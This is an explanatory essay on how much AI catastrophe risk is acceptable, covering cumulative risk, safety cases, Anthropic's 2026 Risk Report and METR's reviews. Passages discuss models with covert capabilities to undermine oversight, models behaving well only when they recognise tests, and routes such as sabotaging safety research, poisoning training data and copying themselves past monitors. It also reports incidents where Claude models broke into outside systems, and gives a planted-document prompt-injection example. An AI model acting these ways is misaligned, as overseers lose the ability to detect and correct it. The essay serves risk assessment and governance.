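A model that sped up medical research enough to save 8,000 lives would offset the expected deaths, although no later cure can make up for extinction. The expected death toll shows that a one-in-a-million risk is not negligible, but it isn't enough to determine *r*.

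Häggström declines to give a value for the Faust parameter. He says only that it is far above 1 in 10³⁰ and far below the present danger, which he estimates at well into double-digit percentages. He accepts that others may dispute that estimate, but wants developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

Koessler and colleagues say regulators set a numerical risk limit by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying another industry, or comparing costs with benefits. Shipping regulators combined the last two by working out how much benefit aviation delivers for each expected death and applying that ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would leave out much of what AI might offer, such as basic scientific discoveries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists how much risk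 to accept as an open problem.

### Why developers test for capabilities instead

Most AI policies set capability thresholds rather than a limit on risk. The developer tests whether the model can do something dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, and adds safeguards if it can, without calculating the probability of a disaster. Koessler and colleagues think this is reasonable for now. There have been few accidents to learn from, and nobody understands well how the models work. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about terrorists and weak points in society's defences, so neither has all the relevant facts. A company also has a motive to produce a low risk estimate if it may proceed only when the estimate is low.

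But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society can defend itself. For example, suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic, and its analysts believe that 20 groups a year would try to cause one with the model's help. The model would reach that limit if it raised each group's chance of success by 1 in 20,000, so the developer sets the capability threshold at the level of skill that would have this effect. If 200 groups turn out to be trying, a model can pass the capability test and still add nearly 1 in 100 to the yearly chance of a pandemic.

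If a developer sets thresholds for biology and hacking without estimating the risk each allows, it may also be tolerating ten times as much risk from one as from the other. Choosing the thresholds is still an implicit decision about how much risk is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend setting limits on both risk and ability. A company or, better, a regulator would first state how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then trace how a model could lead to harm and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Developers would test their models against that level day to day. Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would for now treat them as one consideration among several.

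### Whether the people at risk must agree

Häggström compares a developer releasing a powerful model to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge, except that the driver asks the passengers first. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car.

Consent already affects how much risk people tolerate from nuclear power. The British limit for workers is ten times looser than the one for the public, and an obvious justification is that workers choose the job and are paid for it. By this reasoning, the limit for AI should be even stricter than the public one, because people can move away from a reactor but not from a global catastrophe.

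Doctors need the informed consent of each patient, but this can't work for whole populations. If everyone on Earth had to agree, a single refusal would block any project that affected everyone, and technological progress would stop. If fewer had to agree, some people could not opt out, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would not call that informed consent. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks this has not happened.

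Collective consent affects who should choose *r*, though it doesn't determine what *r* should be. A 2 percent Faust parameter reflects one person's taste for knowledge and willingness to gamble. Other people may be far more cautious, and children and future generations can't state a preference. An elected government has a much better claim than a company to choose *r* for everyone, which is also why Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds.

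### Small risks that add up

Even a limit that everyone accepted could fail if developers applied it to each step separately. In *Time for caution*, Thoma (2022) argues that this is a general weakness of precautionary principles. They call for precautions once a harm is serious and likely enough, but the risks that meet this threshold have usually built up over many choices. No single cigarette gives a smoker a significant chance of cancer, so a precautionary principle applied to each cigarette separately never gives the smoker a reason to stop. The principle has to cover the whole series of choices to be useful.

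Thoma sees two reasons people will still put off acting. The point where the total risk becomes too high is usually vague, so one more step never seems to make the difference. People also tend to disregard risks they have already survived, and if they start counting from zero each time, the total never reaches the limit.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies this argument to AI. Each decision to build or deploy a slightly better model adds very little to the chance of extinction and promises considerable benefits, so a decision-maker who considers it alone will probably go ahead. Someone who considers all such decisions together would probably be cautious. The precautionary principle does not specify which view to take, and the two conflict, so no choice satisfies both. Vredenburgh expects culture and habit to determine which view people take, and the slow response to climate change makes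 her pessimistic about how far ahead politicians will look.

The graded rule is open to the same objection, although it puts the burden of proof on developers. If the developer proves that each step's risk is safely below *r*, the rule allows every step.

If each step has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe and the steps are independent, the chance of surviving *n* steps is (1 − *p*)ⁿ and the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2 percent, the chance of surviving is 98 percent after one step, about 96 percent after two and about 49 percent after 35.

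| Risk per step | Total after 10 steps | Total after 35 steps | Total after 100 steps | Steps to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 18 percent | 51 percent | 87 percent | 35 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 percent | 3.4 percent | 9.5 percent | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 percent | 0.35 percent | 1 percent | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 percent | 0.0035 percent | 0.01 percent | about 693,000 |

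Häggström raises this problem against Aaronson's figure of 2 percent. If that risk is acceptable for one OpenAI model, it is presumably acceptable for OpenAI's next model and for each new version of its competitors' models. If the industry took one such risk a month, the cumulative chance of extinction would reach 50 percent in just under three years.

### When the steps are not independent

The simple formula can be badly wrong, because the outcome of one step is often evidence about the risk of the next. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the usual way of training models is dangerous, in which case every step carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and that otherwise no step carries any. The first step then carries a 2 percent risk, as before. But the total risk can never exceed 10 percent, however many steps developers take, because there is a 90 percent chance that the method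 is safe. After ten steps without a catastrophe, the chance that the method is dangerous falls to about 1.2 percent, and the risk of the next step to about 0.24 percent.

Developers may also learn to make their models safer. If the first step has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and each later step is 10 percent less risky than the one before, the total risk levels off at about 18 percent. If the risk halves with each step, the total stays below 4 percent. If the risk stays constant, however small, catastrophe becomes almost certain in the long run. Anyone who wants to keep taking steps indefinitely therefore needs the risk per step to fall fast enough to keep the total low.

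The risk could also rise. A method that is harmless in weak models might become dangerous only when a model is capable enough to deceive its testers, and then a long record of safe steps would be little evidence that the next one is safe. If the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and doubles with every step, the total is only 3 percent after five steps, so the safety record would probably still be clean, but it reaches 72 percent after ten.

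More capable models may well be more dangerous, so the optimistic cases are hard to rely on. Surviving ten scaling steps should reassure people only to the extent that the danger would have appeared during them.

### Budgets, monthly ceilings and a single verdict

The most direct remedy is to limit the total risk and divide it among the steps. If society will accept a total risk of 2 percent and expects 35 steps, each step may carry a risk of about 1 in 1,750. A regulator doesn't need to know whether the risks are independent, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is never greater than the sum of the individual chances.

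Similarly, Koessler and colleagues report that rocket regulators in the United States used to set separate limits for the risks of debris, toxic gas and blast from a single launch, each of 30 in a million, but replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total is about the same, but a launch company can now accept more risk from one danger if it reduces the risk from another.

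A risk budget for AI is harder to manage because nobody knows how many steps there will be or how to divide the budget among competing companies. One solution is to let each step use half of what is left. If the total were 2 percent, the first step could use 1 percent, the second 0.5 percent, and so on, without the budget ever running out. By the tenth step, though, the limit would be about 1 in 51,000. Shrinking limits fit the idea of becoming stricter as capability rises, but developers might find it impossible to prove that they had met one that low.

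Regulators should also fix the risk budget in advance and enlarge it only in response to new evidence about future risk. A company that has used up its share may want to start again from zero, and it can correctly point out that nothing went wrong and that its decisions now can't change past risk. But if regulators accept this argument after every step, the 2 percent limit applies to each step separately, and the total risk keeps growing.

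A monthly ceiling on risk removes the need to count steps. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) tentatively proposes a US rule that no company may incur more than about a 1 percent existential risk per month. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk for the period ahead, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. A company would breach the ceiling by running a dangerous model internally, even if it never released the model.

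The 1 percent figure rests on illustrative guesses about the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project supposes that at full speed this period would last a year and a half, with a 75 percent chance that AI systems irreversibly take over. It thinks regulation could cut that risk to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months, and a 1 percent risk in each gives a total risk of about 42 percent.

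These forecasters call their ceiling "enormously high", and compare it with American aviation, where the limit for a catastrophic failure is 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The Health and Safety Executive based its nuclear limits on the risks people put up with, whereas the AI Futures Project based its ceiling on how low one country could push the risk without losing its lead. Such a ceiling may be the best that a government acting alone can do, but the risk it allows is not acceptable.

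A monthly ceiling also doesn't limit the total risk. The regulation is meant to slow companies down, and if it stretched the 18 months to 30, three companies at the ceiling would bring the total to about 60 percent. Five companies at the ceiling over the original 18 months would reach the same total. A government could prevent this by also setting an overall limit and lowering the monthly ceiling whenever the period grew longer or another company joined.

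The remaining option is to judge the whole programme, by asking whether people should pursue this route to more capable AI at all. Nobody can then hide a large risk by dividing it into small ones, and there is no risk budget to reset. This is also the only remedy that deals properly with what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, in which AI gradually weakens many connected institutions until a shock brings them down. Vredenburgh compares this to the years before a financial crisis, when banks ran down their reserves and the system seemed sound until it had lost too much resilience. No single model would be responsible for such a collapse, so a budget divided among models would not cover it. Vredenburgh suggests monitoring the whole system, as central banks do when they test how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

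A single, permanent verdict on scaling would require people to judge models that nobody has designed yet, when they know least about the risks. They also couldn't revise it as they learned more. A government could instead limit the total risk from the whole programme, allot part of that limit to each step, and review the programme at fixed intervals. Developers would then need strong grounds for believing both that the next step is safe enough and that its risk fits within what remains of the limit.

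## What counts as strong grounds for believing the risk is low

Finding nothing alarming in months of testing is good evidence that a model is safe if the tests would almost certainly have exposed a dangerous one, but it means very little if a dangerous model would probably have passed too.

Engineers in older industries also look for positive evidence of safety, meaning reasons to expect a system to work safely beyond a failure to find faults. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, give the example of aircraft. Planes are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout their development. Manufacturers also run tests, such as checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, but these are only one part of the argument for safety. Feakins and colleagues think the case for releasing a frontier model usually amounts to the developer having looked for problems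 at the end of development and found none.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Other industries followed after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited the older practice of checking designs against fixed rules. Under that practice, developers had little reason to look for dangers the rules didn't cover.

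Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch what one might look like for a present-day model:

1. **Setting.** Anyone with a free online account can use the model, and staff review suspected misuse. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model and for a limited amount of extra training. Beyond that, the developer must write a new one.
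2. **Claim.** The probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million a year.
3. **Sub-claims.** Experts have identified the abilities a model would need to cause such an event, and this model has none of them.
4. **Evidence.** The developer supplies records of the expert consultation, test results, a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much more capable it could become after release.

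The developer writes the case that the risk is low, an independent reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a board or regulator decides. All three assume the system is unsafe until they find the argument convincing. The graded rule likewise puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the system is safe.

Buhl and colleagues offer the limit of 1 in 10 million only as an illustration, and it is hard to see how tests of a model's abilities could establish a figure that low. But their sketch does show that a safety case must both establish that the model stayed below the capability thresholds in the developer's own policy and explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough.

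### Models too weak to do the harm

The sketch relies on the simplest kind of safety argument, an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. If that is true, nobody needs to know whether the model would try, how many criminals want to use it or how well its safeguards work.

The argument fails once a model acquires the ability, and it becomes hard to support well before that. Testers need tasks that a dangerous model could do and a harmless one couldn't. As models improve, they pass nearly all of these, and the scores no longer show how close the models are to the dangerous level. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in August that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate in this way, which lowered its confidence. By then, its Claude models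 were writing a large majority of the code in its products. Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the same question with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An inability argument is weak when well-informed people can't agree whether a model has crossed the threshold.

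Developers then need to argue either that safeguards would prevent the harm even if a capable model attempted it (a control argument) or that the model is unlikely to attempt it (an alignment argument). Both are harder to support, because testers can't simply ask a model to demonstrate its intentions, as they can with an ability. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

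### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company publishes under its Responsible Scaling Policy, contains an argument of this harder kind. The report covers models that existed on 15 July 2026. The most capable were Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. The report deals with misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment is the most formal of the three.

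Anthropic counts a model's processing as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles the company wrote for the model. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how Anthropic breaks down the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment. Anthropic first separates out misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose, and harm that comes by any route other than eight it lists. The eight routes include a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and copying itself outside the company.

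The remaining risk comes from three kinds of misalignment: misalignment the company already knows about, possible unknown misalignment that is pervasive and affects behaviour in a wide range of situations, and possible unknown misalignment that is context-dependent and appears only in situations narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm nobody prevents. Eight claims provide the estimates for these three factors.

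| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or unknown context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
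| 6 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The list of threats | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low |

Covert capabilities, the subject of Claim 1, are abilities a model could use to deliberately undermine oversight, for instance by planning without leaving a trace in its written reasoning. Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1. Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment, but this is good evidence that there is none only if the models are bad at hiding it.

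Claim 3 rests on four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's assessment of the current ones each make severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave make it "somewhat unlikely", because the resulting misbehaviour was easy to spot. An examination of the training process also makes it "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four are supposed to make it "very unlikely".

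The blogger Mowshowitz goes through Anthropic's argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The claims imply that the risk from the eight listed routes is very low, but Anthropic rated it "low" because it had become more uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" after recent cybersecurity incidents.

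Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. It also acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Each of these would make a clean record less reassuring.

The remaining limitation is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. This matters most for the graded rule, because the argument covers only models that already exist. Even if it is sound, it justifies continuing to use Model 2 but doesn't settle whether to train a successor. Anthropic had admitted something similar in April in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), where it called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models" and judged that its methods were not rigorous enough for more capable future models.

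### Whether the words add up

Multiplying "unlikely" by "somewhat likely" requires turning both into numbers first, and the result depends heavily on how the claims are related.

Suppose that "unlikely" means 15 percent and "somewhat unlikely" means 35 percent, and that a reviewer of Claim 3 starts from even odds. If the four lines of evidence are independent, together they lower the probability of severe pervasive misalignment to about 0.9 percent, which most people would call very unlikely. But they aren't independent, since at least two assume that the models can't hide much. If they overlap completely, the four together are no stronger than the best one alone, and the probability is 15 percent. The true figure is presumably in between, but we can't tell where from the confidence words.

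Doubt about Claim 1 is a further problem. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that it is false, and that if it is, the clean record provides no evidence and the reviewer would put the probability of severe pervasive misalignment at 30 percent. Even if that probability is only 0.9 percent when Claim 1 is true, the overall probability is about 5 percent. Most of that comes from the case where Claim 1 is false, which the evidence doesn't address.

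Separate pieces of evidence for a conclusion can together make it more likely, but a chain of probable steps becomes less likely to hold with each step added. Part of Claim 5 is such a chain. A misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, some would probably happen where the company can see them, the company would probably notice at least one, and it would then probably prevent the harm. If each step has an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 41 percent chance. For the whole chain to have an 80 percent chance, each step would need a chance of about 95 percent.

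Some of the terms are also missing or disputed. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic gives no value for how much harm to expect if unknown pervasive misalignment exists. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 because he thinks a company is unlikely to have mitigated a fault it failed to detect. He also points out that Claim 8 rates one part of the risk as "low", so the total could not have been "very low" in any case.

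Claim 7 is the hardest to assess. The company thinks its list is sufficient, roughly because it tried hard to think of other routes to catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that the company's answers to eight known dangers are a poor guide to how it would cope with a ninth, because it prepared specifically for those eight. A company could test this by having outsiders devise new threats and checking whether its existing defences handled them.

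Anthropic's verdict may still be right, and the argument gives decent reasons to think the July models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But a "low" risk could mean 1 in 50 or 1 in 10,000, and a regulator with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would need to know which.

### How much evidence a low limit demands

The evidence a developer needs depends on the risk limit and on how dangerous the model seemed beforehand. The calculation is easiest in odds. If a reviewer thinks a model has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the odds against it are 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. A limit of 0.25 percent, or 1 in 400, requires odds of at least 399 to 1.

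New evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the model were safe than if it were dangerous. To raise the odds from 32 to 399, the developer needs evidence with a ratio of about 12.5. The table gives the ratios for other limits and starting points.

| Probability of catastrophe before the new evidence | Limit of 1 percent | Limit of 0.25 percent | Limit of 1 in 1,000 | Limit of 1 in 1,000,000 |
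|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 3 | 12 | 31 | 31,000 |
| 20 percent | 25 | 100 | 250 | 250,000 |

A reviewer who starts with a 20 percent estimate that a model is dangerous needs a likelihood ratio about eight times as strong as one who starts at 3 percent to reach the same conclusion. Experts disagree at least that much about how likely advanced models are to be dangerous, so a safety case could satisfy one competent reviewer but not another.

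A ratio of 13 is hard for a test to achieve. Even if safe models always passed, a dangerous one would have to fail 12 times out of 13. If a dangerous model has an even chance of being able to recognise tests, and behaves well whenever it does, the ratio can't exceed 2. Four such tests could give a ratio of up to 16 if the model had a separate even chance of recognising each one. But if a model that recognises one test recognises them all, even a hundred tests can't raise the ratio above 2.

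Developers therefore need several kinds of evidence that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Safeguards can also reduce the risk. If tests supplied a ratio of 4, the probability would fall from 3 percent to about 0.77 percent, and safeguards with a 70 percent chance of stopping a dangerous model would bring the risk just below 0.25 percent. None of these figures include the separate risk that the argument itself contains a mistake.

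### What tests miss

No set of tests can cover every situation a widely used model will meet, and the most important untested situations may differ from the tested ones in ways that testers can't reproduce. Mowshowitz observes that context-dependent misalignment might appear only when the model is confident nobody is testing it, or when it has enough power to gain from misbehaving. Testers can't safely give a model real power over something important to see what it does.

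Anthropic holds that models' awareness of tests only partly undermines its alignment assessment. Mowshowitz expects this awareness to undermine the assessment much more if the model is dangerous. This seems right, because a dangerous model has a reason to behave differently when it recognises a test, while a harmless one will pass either way.

Models can also do damage by mistaking a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

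Anthropic's search for these incidents also shows that a clean result can be weak evidence. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Mowshowitz sees the episode as a reason to doubt the claim that Anthropic would notice a misaligned model.

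### Who should judge the evidence

Developers who write their own safety cases have an interest in a favourable result. A company that knows how it will measure alignment may also end up training its models to do well on that measure. Anthropic had Claude review the August risk assessment, and Claude raised this concern too.

Outside reviewers have already disagreed with Anthropic on important points. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judges that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then examined the August argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up their verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. The three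 reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither.

METR later got much more access, but the public did not. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers have an independent opinion they can't check. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable. A regulator required to keep trade secrets confidential could see all of it and ask several teams to assess it separately.

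Older safety engineering offers standards for what those teams should expect. Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin the safety case before they build a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. Developers would first list the hazards, then record what they did about each one. For a frontier model, they might change the training to limit its knowledge of biological weapons, or decide whether the extra performance from reasoning that people can't read is worth the risk. A case written just before release easily becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", which merely approves a decision already made. The graded rule also requires the earlier start, because training a model can itself be a capability step.

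These standards improve the argument but can't supply missing knowledge. Aircraft engineers understand fairly well why an engine fails, but nobody has a comparable understanding of how training gives a model its aims. Buhl and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in older industries, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say safety cases can create false confidence.

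Some AI researchers suggest that reviewers also read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered this method and rejected it, and that its inventors meant it to replace safety cases. These objections are a reason to design the method carefully, but a well-funded opponent would still be one of the better remedies for developers assessing their own systems.

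Companies' published policies fall far short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve policies on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. The scores cover only written policies, so companies' actual practice may be better or worse.

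All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most of the policies say only that the company "may consider" significant actions such as pausing development, and don't make clear who could veto a decision to continue. Under such a policy, the company could go ahead even if a reviewer found the evidence too weak.

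## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened

Motor insurers estimate the chance of a crash from past crashes, but nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe this way because none has happened. The absence of past cases also rules out little. Suppose developers have taken 35 capability steps without a disaster. If each step had carried an 8 percent risk, they would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of avoiding disaster. Their record is decent evidence against risks above 8 percent per step, but a 1 percent risk would usually produce the same record. To exclude a risk of 1 in 1,000 with equal confidence, developers would need about 3,000 steps without a disaster, each as dangerous as the step they are about to take.

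Counting also requires knowing what to count. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with a new drug. Regulators may not know how often the drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. Analysts of frontier AI can't even list all the harms whose probabilities they want to estimate.

### Tracing how a disaster could happen

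When there are no past catastrophes to count, the simplest alternative is a scenario model, which follows a disaster step by step from its source to the damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and both sudden and gradual loss of control. In the weapons scenario, the source is a model with dangerous abilities, the event is the release of a biological or similar agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The paper's flowcharts show where someone could interrupt each sequence, which helps a developer choose safeguards, but they don't give a probability that a regulator could compare with a limit of 1 in 1,000.

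Probabilistic risk assessment assigns a probability to each step that could lead to an accident. Engineers developed it for spacecraft and nuclear plants, and the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was an early landmark. Engineers draw a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, or an event tree, which works forwards from a first failure through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose a model could copy itself out of a company only by defeating both an access control and a monitor, and each fails once in 100 attempts. Both would fail once in 10,000 attempts if the failures are unrelated, but once in 100 if whatever defeats one also defeats the other.

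*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that the method needs substantial changes for use on AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, and a capable model may fail in ways that assessors did not anticipate. In the adapted method, assessors list what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. They suppose that one item at a time reaches its highest plausible level, and trace the harm that could follow. In one example, an attacker plants a document among those an AI system consults, and the system later follows instructions hidden in it and sends private data to an outsider.

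The assessors then place each pathway's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and a workbook combines these into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they cover many dangers roughly.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of how the steps depend on one another. Arrows link causes to effects, and a table for each effect gives its probability under every combination of its causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance that a model can write convincing fraudulent emails. A company's chance of a break-in is 10 percent if the model can and 2 percent if it can't, or 4.4 percent overall. If testers then find strong signs of the ability and raise the 30 percent to 90, the chance of a break-in rises to 9.2 percent.

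In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) use fraudulent email as a case study and break the threat into variables that evaluators could measure, though they don't propose a definitive threshold. They also reviewed the cyber thresholds in company policies and found that these typically didn't specify who would attack whom, or how. Large networks of causes and effects are hard to fill in, because an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities.

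### Disasters written for insurers

In 2024 the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specified the hour, the weight of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but with that much detail an insurer could work out which of its policies would pay.

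Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, in a process they call dark speculation. One team would describe possible catastrophes in similar detail, and separate underwriters would estimate how often each might occur and how much damage it would do. For example, an event that strikes once in 500 years and costs $100 billion would add $200 million to the expected annual loss. The two groups would then repeat the exercise, each learning from the other.

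Their mathematical model divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each repetition of the process moves some events out of the last group. Under what they consider reasonable assumptions about costs, the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than the historical record alone. The model also supports keeping the two teams independent. This makes sense because adding detail to a story makes it less probable but often more convincing, and its writers are the most likely to be convinced.

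However, insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked what an attack would cost them, not how likely it was. Underwriters know the price of buildings and hospital treatment, but they have no comparable information about the chance that a model deceives its developers. Dark speculation would therefore probably be more useful for estimating the size of an AI catastrophe than its probability.

### Asking experts

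All these methods need someone to supply numbers where data are missing. In a structured elicitation, a facilitator asks each expert for a best guess and a range, shows the group everyone's reasons, and lets people revise their estimates. The alternative is to ask forecasters with good track records. But forecasters who have predicted elections well may not be as good at estimating how much a language model helps with one stage of a cyberattack.

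*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how another research group applied elicitation to cyberattacks. Experts, some human and some simulated by language models, translated scores on hacking tests into estimates of how many attackers there would be, how often each would strike, how often each stage of an attack would succeed and how much damage would follow. The group found that AI raised the risk across the types of attack it modelled, sometimes by giving attackers new abilities and sometimes by letting them attack more often. Simulated experts cost little, and some studies find that their estimates correlate well with human ones, but using them means relying on language models to judge the danger of language models.

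The same paper reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed what such methods can't yet do. Many of the estimates are lower bounds, because analysts model only a few of a vast number of scenarios. A lower bound can be enough for deciding which safeguard to buy first, but it can't show that a step passes the graded rule, which requires an upper bound.

Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent. But a language model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too, so a complete attack may be much more likely to succeed than these estimates imply. Analysts could model the dependencies between inputs, but they would have to consider 10 pairs for five inputs and 45 for ten.

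Validating these models is even harder. Actuaries can check flood models against records of floods, but analysts hope to prevent the events that would test a model of AI catastrophe. They can test parts of a model, for instance by running a trial of how much a language model helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the experts' guess. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models on different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but both show that the same one of three safeguards helps most. Consistent results about which safeguard helps most may be the best these methods can offer for now, but the graded rule requires an absolute figure.

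### When the safety argument is itself wrong

Even a precise estimate usually leaves out the chance that the argument behind it is mistaken. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) ask what people should believe after reading a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the proposition that the report's argument is sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true, but its readers want P(X), the probability of X whether or not A is true.

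The catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with the argument unsound, and these cases exclude each other. So P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). The probability that X and A are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of X given A, and the same holds for "not A". Substituting gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the argument is flawed. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would lower the total by only about 0.1 percent.

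A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though they have every reason to be careful. Mistakes can lie in the theory, in the model that applies it, or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his time left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

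A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure. That matters for an estimate of 30 percent, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be wrong too, and they apply the formula to it. If there is a 90 percent chance that readers should take the report's figure at face value, the total risk is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times that figure.

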